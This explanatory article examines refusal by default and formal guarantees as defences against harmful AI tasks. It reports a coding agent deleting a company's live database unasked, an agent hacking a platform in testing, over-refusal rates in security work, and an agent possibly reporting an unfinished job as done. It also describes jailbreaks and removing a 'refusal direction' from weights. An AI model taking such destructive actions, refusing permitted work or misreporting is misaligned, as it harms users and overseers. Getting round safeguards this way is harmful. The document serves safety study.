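# Refusal by default and formal safety guarantees as defences against harmful AI tasks

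## Harmful tasks, refusal and kinds of guarantee

Refusal by default and formal safety guarantees are two proposed ways of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Both respond to the way companies mostly teach chatbots and similar systems to decline harmful requests, which is to train them on examples and then test whether the training worked. A system that refuses by default acts only when there is sufficient evidence that acting is safe. A formal guarantee backs a system's safety with a mathematical argument, which may set an upper limit on how often the system fails or prove that it cannot fail in certain ways. The proposals draw on statistics, computer security and software verification, and they differ considerably in how much they promise and what they assume.

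### Harmful requests and harmful actions

A harmful task is a request or action that a stated policy forbids because of the damage it could cause. The definition refers to a policy because the word "harmful" alone is too vague to use in testing a system, let alone in proving anything about it. A system refuses when it declines to carry out a request or action.

The stock example of a harmful answer is instructions for building a bomb from household materials, which do damage when a reader acts on them. An AI agent, a system that can use tools and change things outside the conversation, can do damage directly. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a case from 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent called Cursor, running the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's live database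 and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the agent had hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, assuming this would affect only the test environment. Railway's interface ran the command without a confirmation step. The recent backups were on the same volume, so PocketOS had to fall back on a copy three months old.

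PocketOS had given the agent routine work, so a safeguard that screened only the user's requests would have found nothing harmful. Any refusal had to come later, at the deletion command.

Many requests are also dual-use, meaning that the same information can serve good and bad ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the main weaknesses of national plans for responding to biological threats. A student, a civil servant or an attacker could ask this, and the system usually can't check who is asking. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, give the example of laboratory protocols that are useful for both benign and harmful bioengineering. They add that a user can split some harmful tasks into steps that each look innocent. Someone might ask in one conversation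 how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires need to touch. A policy that judges one message at a time will not detect that the two questions are part of the same task.

### How a language model writes, and how developers tune it

Most of the systems at issue contain a large language model, a program that continues text. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, give a plain account of the procedure. The program splits its input into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts them into lists of numbers. From these it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

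P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Because the program samples tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different responses, and a refusal is only one of them. The forbidden response also has a probability above zero, unless the sampling step discards unlikely tokens. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who sends the request ten times has nearly a 10% chance of getting an answer.

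Developers shape these probabilities in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, and acquires its general abilities, including dangerous knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples that show the responses developers want, such as a refusal of the bomb request. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's responses, and developers use the ratings to train a second program, the reward model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the reward model as predicting human preference and giving any text a single numerical score. Developers then train the language model further to produce responses that score well. An AI model can replace the human raters. In Constitutional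 AI, a method from Anthropic, a model uses a written list of principles to compare responses.

Each of these steps changes how likely the program is to refuse certain requests, but none adds a rule that the program must check before answering.

### Guards: sound, permissive, exact

Developers rarely rely on the tuned model alone. They add guards, which are procedures that inspect a request or output and pass or block it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual components as banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, a second model that acts as judge and, for agents, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computation and some attacks get past them.

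Amer and colleagues also define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns "block" or "pass". A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both.

Soundness or permissiveness alone is trivial to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests and the policy forbids 10 of them. The guard that blocks everything stops all 10 but also turns away 990 legitimate requests, an extreme case of over-refusal (declining what the policy permits). The guard that passes everything stops none of the 10 but gives the right verdict on 99% of requests. A guard's high accuracy therefore means little until one knows how common forbidden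 requests are.

How hard it is for a guard to be both sound and permissive depends on the policy. A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly. For some policies about what an output means or does, no algorithm gives the right verdict every time, so the designer has to choose which kind of mistake to accept more of. Refusal by default favours soundness, but Amer and colleagues point out that it can also be dangerous, because a blocked output may contain a warning or remedy that somebody needed.

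### Three strengths of guarantee

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) sorts claims that a system will not carry out harmful tasks into three levels of strength, based on the range of situations each claim covers.

An empirical guarantee covers only the cases someone has tested. Testers often obtain one by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find inputs that make it misbehave. For example, "None of our 520 prompts produced a harmful output" is an empirical guarantee about those 520 prompts.

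A statistical guarantee, which Moon and Varshney call distributional, bounds the failure rate under stated sampling assumptions. If a model produces harm on 1% of the prompts from some source, the chance that 299 independently drawn prompts all produce no harm is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. A tester who sees no harm in 299 such draws can therefore state with 95% confidence that the harm rate on that source is below 1%.

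A universal guarantee rules out failure in every case that a proof covers. Moon and Varshney proved one for PocketFlow, a small software framework for building agents. They showed that whatever action the AI issues, the software between the AI and the outside world passes on only the effects that a written policy allows. Their proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions, so it holds however well or badly the model was trained.

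Every guarantee depends on a set of assumptions and on what counts as failure. The tester with 299 clean results assumes that the prompts were drawn independently, that real users will send similar prompts, and that whoever scored the outputs recognised any harm. Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect passes through the verified layer. Their theorem does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware, or whether what the model writes is true.

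The PocketOS deletion shows how much such details matter. A rule against deleting live databases is easy to write, but a guard can apply it only with a correct record of which volumes hold live data, and the agent was wrong about exactly that. A rule that a person must confirm every deletion needs no such record, so guarantees about it are much easier to prove, but it requires many tedious confirmations. Even this rule would fail if the agent had a credential that let it reach the cloud provider by another route.

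In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make any guarantee depend on a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. Casper and colleagues use an older engineering distinction between verification, which justifies the claim that a system meets its specification, and validation, which ensures that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. A proof can settle verification, but validation remains a matter of judgement, and even a flawless proof doesn't protect anyone if the specification is wrong.

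### How far testing can go

Some researchers consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that red-teaming finds real faults that developers can fix, but they deny that it gives a rigorous guarantee, since testers can miss serious failures. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had evaluated for months before release and whose precautions users got around within a day. People trying to break a system search for prompts that work rather than sampling them at random. Casper and colleagues cite a large competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Some models can now also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which weakens even a well-designed evaluation.

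Another problem is arithmetical, and Kaur (2026) works it out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a model produces harm either at some rate p or at half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public test set, starting from even odds.

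| Harm rate p under the worse hypothesis | Factor applied to the odds by 520 clean results | Probability of the worse hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% |

A test run with no failures is good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. A very rare harm can still matter most, as with usable instructions for a biological weapon.

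Many engineers would take this as an argument for better tests, and Kaur largely agrees, comparing AI evaluation with the history of drug approval. Regulators once took the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, they demanded preregistered trials large enough to detect harm, and nobody concluded that trials were useless. Skilled attacks can also make up for running fewer tests. Kaur imagines a campaign of attacks that would succeed with probability 0.9 against an unsafe model and 0.1 against a safe one. One failure of such a campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts when the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, and the two probabilities would be hard to measure for a real campaign, but Kaur seems right that effort is better spent on skilled attacks than on more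 prompts.

Another argument for current practice is that it combines several safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. If two filters each miss 1 harmful request in 100, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But two filters trained on similar examples will probably miss some of the same requests, and an attacker needs only one prompt that gets past both. Layered safeguards have made attacks more laborious without stopping them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described the success rate of attacks as falling but still relatively high.

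Testing and layered defences are the more practical choice for now. Casper and colleagues judge that quantitative verification is neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems, so a developer releasing a product this year has few alternatives to testing and layers. But ordinary engineering supports this approach less than it seems to. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit a deeper theory of structures for the later fall in failures to under 0.4% per decade. Moon and Varshney cite the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost. The rods are a layer of defence, but their designers chose them because they work no matter what has gone wrong elsewhere.

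The disagreement is sharpest over rare and catastrophic harms. Kaur calculates that a developer who runs 100,000 independent prompts, and asks only that a clean run halve the odds of the worse hypothesis, can certify nothing about harms rarer than roughly 1.4 in 100,000. For those harms, Kaur wants to rely on other kinds of evidence. Nobody knows which harms are that rare, because the base rates for categories such as chemical and biological weapons are contested and largely unmeasured.

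## What refusing by default means and what it costs

A system must respond to a request even when nobody knows how likely it is to cause harm. Refusal by default means declining in such cases, while compliance by default means going ahead unless there is sufficient evidence of harm. Computer security specialists chose between these rules for files and accounts half a century ago, but their reasoning only partly applies to AI.

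### Fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that control who may read or change stored information. One of these, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. A system built this way refuses every request unless a rule permits it. In an airline's booking system, for example, a reservation agent might have permission to look up passengers by name, and a boarding agent might also have permission to print the whole passenger list. Nobody needs to write a rule that stops the reservation agent from printing the list, because no rule allows it.

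Saltzer and Schroeder argue that the designers of a large system will think too little about some of its objects, and that a neglected object is safer closed than open. People also find errors quickly in rules that grant access, because these errors tend to lock out somebody who should get in. An error in a rule that excludes people tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, and this can go unnoticed for a long time.

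Refusing by default can apply to a system's inner workings as well as its stated policy. If the filter that checks a chatbot's answers crashes, a fail-open design sends the answers out unchecked, while a fail-closed design blocks them. A company can therefore publish a strict policy and still unintentionally run a system that complies by default whenever something breaks.

The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to evidence. A file system knows its users and files, and its guard checks what a user presents, such as a password, against a record. A chatbot receives free text, and nobody can list every safe request in advance, so it has to estimate whether a request is safe, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised that refusing access has drawbacks. They counted unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside theft and tampering, and offered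 their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### The decision rule

Suppose that acting on a request brings a benefit B if the request is harmless and does damage H if it is harmful, and that declining brings neither. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, acting has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pH. This is positive when

p < B / (B + H)

The threshold falls as the possible damage grows. If the damage would be ten times the benefit, acting is worthwhile as long as p is below about 0.09. If the damage would be 10,000 times the benefit, the threshold is about 0.0001.

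Both defaults can use this threshold, but compliance by default compares it with the best estimate of p, while refusal by default compares it with an upper bound, a value that p is unlikely to exceed given the evidence. Suppose the best estimate is 0.00005, half the threshold, and the upper bound is 0.001, ten times the threshold. A system that complies by default acts and expects to gain about 0.5. A system that refuses by default declines the same request, because acting would lose about 9 on average if p were as high as the upper bound.

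A best estimate can already take the bad case into account, so the cautious rule is not simply better arithmetic. Suppose there is a 95% chance that requests of this kind are entirely harmless and a 5% chance that p is 0.001. The average p is then 0.00005, and acting on that average gives an expected gain of 0.5 per request. A designer who refuses anyway gives up that gain because they distrust the 5% figure. If the chance of the bad case were 10%, the expected gain would be zero. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance for a harm that has never happened, and attackers look for requests whose danger the designer has underestimated.

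Refusing by default can block many permitted requests. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest would miss one harmful request and flag 9,999 permitted ones. A default-deny rule that can find sufficient evidence of safety for only 60% of permitted requests would refuse 399,960 of them, even on the generous assumption that it never clears a harmful one.

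| Outcome for 1,000,000 requests | Filter | Default-deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Permitted requests blocked | 9,999 | 399,960 |
| Permitted requests answered | 989,901 | 599,940 |
| Net value if B = 1 and H = 10,000 | 979,901 | 599,940 |

Even with the filter, only about one in 102 blocked requests is harmful. The default-deny rule stops one more harmful request than the filter does, but it also blocks nearly 390,000 more legitimate ones. It is the better choice only if one harmful answer does more damage than about 390,000 ordinary answers do good.

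The filter may not stay 99% accurate against attackers, though. If they learn to get 50 of the 100 harmful requests through, the filter's net value drops to 489,901, below that of the default-deny rule. With these values of B and H, the default-deny rule becomes the better choice once 39 harmful requests get past the filter. The choice of default therefore depends heavily on how well a filter works against people who are trying to beat it.

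### Systems with one approved subject

Refusal by default is easiest in a system with one narrow job, because the designer can describe what to allow instead of everything to refuse. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a guarantee. Its method, VALID, uses two language models. L is a capable general model that writes the answers. G is a small "guide" model trained only on text from the approved subject, such as medical questions and answers.

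For each prompt x, L proposes a response y of N tokens. The program then compares how probable y is under L with how probable it is under G. It returns y only if

log₂ [ L(y | x) / G(y) ] ≤ kN

where k is a threshold that the designer sets. Otherwise it discards y and lets L try again, up to T times, and then it abstains. Emde and colleagues prove that the combined system M satisfies, for every possible prompt x,

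M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The bound holds because the program can return y only when L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The chance of proposing and returning y in a single attempt therefore cannot exceed 2^(kN) × G(y), and the chance over T attempts cannot exceed T times that. The guide does not take the prompt as input, so no jailbreak can change G(y).

This example uses token probabilities from an illustration by Emde and colleagues. Let k be 2 and T be 1, and let L give each token of a 20-token reply a probability of 0.1. If the reply is on topic, G might give each token 0.05. L's probability for each token is then twice G's, which is within the factor of four that the test allows, so the reply passes. If the reply is off topic and G gives each token 0.01, the factor is ten and the program rejects it. The bound for that off-topic reply is 2⁴⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸, whatever the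 user types. A jailbreak that makes L nearly certain to give the reply widens the gap between the two models, so the program still rejects it.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k so that the program wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples, 95% of off-topic samples had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three subjects. On PubMedQA, a test of medical question answering, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when they required a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic sample, and to 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

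The bound applies to each forbidden reply separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with ten requests a second that can tolerate one bad response a year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. But a million forbidden replies, each with a bound of 10⁻⁹, could together appear once in a thousand requests. Adding up the bounds over every forbidden reply is not feasible, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely. Emde and colleagues instead take the worst case over a finite sample of off-topic text, so a reply outside the sample could have a weaker bound.

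The method also restricts a model to a subject without ensuring that its answers are safe. Because G doesn't depend on the prompt, a tax chatbot can correctly reply "Once a year" when asked how often to file a return, but the program might also accept that reply when the question is how often to shower. The guide models are small and often can't distinguish a sentence from its opposite. Emde and colleagues concede that VALID probably can't align a model and can only stop it from answering. A medical chatbot with a tight certificate could still recommend a dangerous dose, since dosage is well within its subject.

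### Approved actions and verified users

Refusal by default suits actions better than text. An agent has a limited set of tools, so a designer can list the calls it may make and block everything else. The list also needs to restrict how each call can be used. At PocketOS, a list that let the agent delete storage volumes without restrictions would have allowed the deletion.

OpenAI's guidance for agents now includes limits of this kind. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who wants ChatGPT to book a business trip to London. The model must first propose a precise mandate to the user, with a $4,000 budget cap and 24 hours to finish, and then stay within it even if exceeding it would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only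 for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

Refusal by default can also block fewer legitimate requests when the system knows who is asking, because it can apply the same decision rule with better evidence. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 anonymous people who ask for help with a piece of malware mean harm, but only 1 in 50,000 vetted staff of security firms do. With B at 1 and H at 10,000, the first risk is ten times the threshold for answering and the second is a fifth of it. The system can then refuse a question from one account and fully answer the same question from another. Stolen and borrowed accounts limit what such checks can achieve. If 1 in 5,000 verified accounts is in the wrong hands, and whoever holds it means harm, the risk is 0.0002, which is twice the threshold, and the system refuses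 again.

The check has to happen outside the conversation, because an attacker can type a claim of authority as easily as anyone else. This check shuts out people who have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them, such as students and independent researchers.

### The defaults that OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI's written default for conversation is compliance. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a partial, safe answer. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new edition's five values is harm minimisation,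 which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The new edition's foundation, however, is faithfulness to human intent.

The revision did not change the default, which is to answer any request that falls under no prohibition. The blogger thezvi compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the absolute prohibitions were unchanged and that the chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, was fundamentally the same.

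OpenAI defended this approach in March 2026 by arguing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. This concern about who should decide is a good objection to screening every request for its social value, but a much weaker one to refusing by default for a short list of catastrophic harms, because people disagree far less about those.

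For actions, the new Spec leans somewhat towards caution. According to thezvi, one rule that only the Spec itself can set requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. A model that lacks evidence about whether its surroundings are real must therefore assume the more dangerous possibility, that they are. The concern is practical, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revision came after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The new Spec is less cautious in another respect, because users can now override the principle that models should control and communicate side effects, which they previously could not. Thezvi regrets this change and finds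 it odd that the rule about simulations mentions only side effects, when an action's direct effects can do just as much damage.

According to thezvi's comparison, OpenAI's Spec consists of rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, emphasises character and virtue. An emphasis on character leaves the model to do more of the weighing in each case. A model that weighs a request on its own best judgement is applying the best-estimate rule, which is compliance by default with an unstated threshold.

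Models also do not always follow their written defaults. CNA reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Models meant to comply by default still refuse many requests that their developers would want them to answer.

### How often models refuse what they should answer

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured such refusals among people with an urgent and legitimate need, using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States. In this competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned event, so in principle every refusal was a mistake. The three models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024.

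The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of requests without them, a ratio of 2.72. They refused most often on some of the most useful work, with refusal rates of 43.8% for system hardening (closing off a system's weak points) and 34.3% for malware analysis. They refused no requests for log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacks.

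Models refused requests more often when students said that their work was authorised. The refusal rate was 21.8% when a student wrote something like "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), against 11.6% otherwise. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authority from these requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that attackers so often claim to be security researchers that models have learned to treat the claim as suspicious. If so, the suspicion is partly reasonable, since a typed claim proves nothing, but it leaves real defenders with no way to show the model that they are authorised. In ordinary security work, authorisation is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role, and Campbell and colleagues want models to be able to take account of it.

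The paper describes the requests without security words as semantically equivalent to the others, but its main comparison sorts real requests by keyword and does not pair each one with a neutral version. Part of the gap in refusal rates could therefore come from differences in what the students were asking for. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals and found them by matching phrases. The published rates imply that the most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a security word and a claim of authority, rests on only about ten conversations. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure, although newer models may behave differently.

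Word lists alone do not explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier given only whether a request contained security words or claims of authority scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given a numerical representation of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to refuse requests because the requests resemble harmful ones in general, which is harder to fix than a list of words.

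Over-refusal also occurs outside security. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used two public sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, XSTest-Safe and OKTest. One of the paper's examples is a question about how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim tuned small open models, which had no prior safety training, on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples each. When the safety examples had the usual form, a stock apology followed by a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the XSTest-Safe questions and 41% of the OKTest questions. It complied with 2% of the requests in each of two harmful sets.

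Kim and Kim then deleted the apology from the training examples and kept the reason. The same model now answered 71% and 60% of the harmless questions. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. They call the safety performance comparable. That is fair for the first set and for their separate jailbreak tests, but a rise from 2% to 6% would matter for a serious harm. The percentages come from small models in a laboratory and do not describe any commercial chatbot, but they show that the wording of a few hundred training examples can move over-refusal by 20 or 30 percentage points.

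### Judging the answer instead of the request

Much of this trouble comes from having only two options, answering in full or declining. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building a bomb. Since it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has used a method it calls safe-completion, which trains models to work out what a safe answer would contain.

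*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how refusing by type of request can fail. In its example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had learned to refuse this way, was given two questions about firing a pyrotechnic device that asked for the same technical figures. It fully answered the neutrally worded question and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Anyone who wanted the figures for a bad purpose could therefore get them by using the neutral wording.

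Safe-completion training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each response between 0 and 1, one for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h. The response earns their product:

r = h × s

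A detailed answer to a dangerous question might have h = 1 and s = 0, for an overall score of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for an overall score of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous specifics and refers the user to licensed professionals might score 0.6. Indirect help also counts as helpfulness, so a refusal that offers useful alternatives can score well too.

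OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity at the same time. The test is now whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but no instructions. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should withhold even information it would otherwise give.

A safe completion reduces H in the decision rule and leaves p unchanged. If leaving out the specifics halves the benefit of an answer, to 0.5, and cuts its possible damage from 10,000 to 10, the threshold rises from 0.0001 to about 0.048. The best estimate of p, 0.00005, and its upper bound, 0.001, are both far below that, so the system should give the partial answer under either default.

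Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in the first pair were identical except that one was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were released products that also differed in many other ways. In the first pair, automated graders rated the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. In the second, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

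Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the controlled safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's.

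OpenAI ran all these evaluations itself, and the prompts came from ordinary use, not determined attackers. Reviewers still judged about one response in ten unsafe. The controlled model also did slightly worse than its twin on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were minor.

The reward formula's lowest value is zero, so training penalizes a catastrophic answer no more than a useless one. A full answer with a 70% chance of scoring as perfectly safe and a 30% chance of scoring zero earns 0.7 on average, which beats a cautious answer that always earns 0.6. The decision rule with H at 10,000 would allow a risk of only 0.01%. Safe-completion training therefore makes compliance by default less wasteful and its mistakes less severe, but it doesn't make a model act only on sufficient evidence of safety.

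### The case for and against

The main argument for refusal by default is that it does not require anyone to predict the attack. A filter that looks for signs of harm can miss a new kind of jailbreak. A bound like Emde and colleagues' covers prompts nobody has thought of yet, because it limits what the system may output, whatever the prompt. The argument is strongest for harms that, by Kaur's arithmetic, are too rare for clean test runs to rule out. Compliance by default needs a best estimate of p, and nobody has a trustworthy one for such harms.

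But refusing by default also harms people with good reasons to ask, and this can itself reduce safety. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can use models without safeguards, while defenders, bound by their employers' rules, rely on models that refuse. The H in the decision rule should be the extra damage that an answer makes possible. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere in a minute, refusing prevents very little, and the defender still loses the full benefit. This objection does not apply to an agent that is about to delete a company's database, because nobody else is about to delete it.

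Refusals may also be less visible than Saltzer and Schroeder assumed. They expected people to notice quickly when a system wrongly locked them out, as a student refused in the middle of an attack would. But an agent that responds to an intrusion on its own may have no one watching. Campbell and colleagues warn that it could meet a refusal halfway through, leave the system exposed and report the job as done. A default-deny rule for agents therefore needs an alarm that tells a person what the system declined to do. Otherwise it loses one of the two reasons for adopting it.

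Refusing by default is also difficult with free text. The system needs positive evidence of safety before it answers, and for an open-ended question that evidence usually comes from another model, which makes mistakes and which attackers can try to fool. Requiring several models to agree can strengthen the evidence but leads to more abstentions. For some policies no guard can be both sound and permissive, so better engineering can reduce these abstentions but not eliminate them.

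Refusal by default therefore makes most sense for agents' irreversible actions, for systems with one narrow job and for the few subjects where a single answer could cost many lives, because in these cases either the list of permitted things is short or H is enormous. In general conversation it loses too many answers, 390,000 in the worked example. Questions about dangerous biology are the hardest because both the possible damage and the legitimate demand are large. For these, OpenAI has trained a model to leave out the dangerous details, so its safety depends on how well that training withstands deliberate attempts to undo it.

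## How refusal is trained into a model and why it gives way

How well refusal training withstands deliberate attack depends on what it changes inside the model.

### Training on pairs

Developers collect two sets of examples. The first pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the second pairs permitted requests with helpful answers. The training program then computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability. To reduce the loss, it adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In a simple version,

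L = L_safe + λ × L_util

L_safe is the sum of −log P over the tokens of each refusal, and L_util is the same sum for each helpful answer. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01. The weight λ sets how much the helpful answers count. If λ is zero, the loss does not penalize the model for refusing everything.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured this trade-off with a similar loss on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests the model answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, and the attack success rate from 0.1% to 1.8%. Their 4,700 permitted requests included 200 that sound dangerous but are not. Without such examples, a model can lower its loss by refusing anything that contains certain words, which is one cause of the over-refusal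 measured in student security competitions.

The loss measures only whether the output is right, not how the model produces it, so the training can be shallow. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a response that begins by refusing or by helping tends to continue that way.

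### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each layer updates a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and a direction in that space is a pattern in which many of the numbers change together.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They did this at many places in the model and kept the one direction that most affected refusal.

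Before any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When Arditi and colleagues erased the chosen direction from the activations, refusals dropped sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Because removing or adding the direction changed whether the models refused, the experiment is evidence that the direction helps cause refusal rather than just accompanying it.

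Anyone who has a model's weights can make the erasure permanent, with little loss of the model's other abilities. Arditi and colleagues tested altered models on 159 harmful requests. Qwen 7B gave a harmful answer to 79% of them. Llama-2 7B did so for 23% with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and for 80% without it. The 80% figure is more relevant for open models, because whoever holds the weights can also delete the system prompt.

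Users of a closed model cannot edit its activations, but their prompts can affect the same direction. Coalson and Hong found that all six kinds of jailbreak they tested weakened it, by as much as 83%. The jailbreaks' text varies widely, but their shared internal effect helps to explain why blocking them one by one has worked so poorly.

### Several directions, still one point of failure

Later research found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two of the results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction that represents harmfulness from one that produces refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the second while the first still indicates that the request is harmful. A separate monitor could read that signal.

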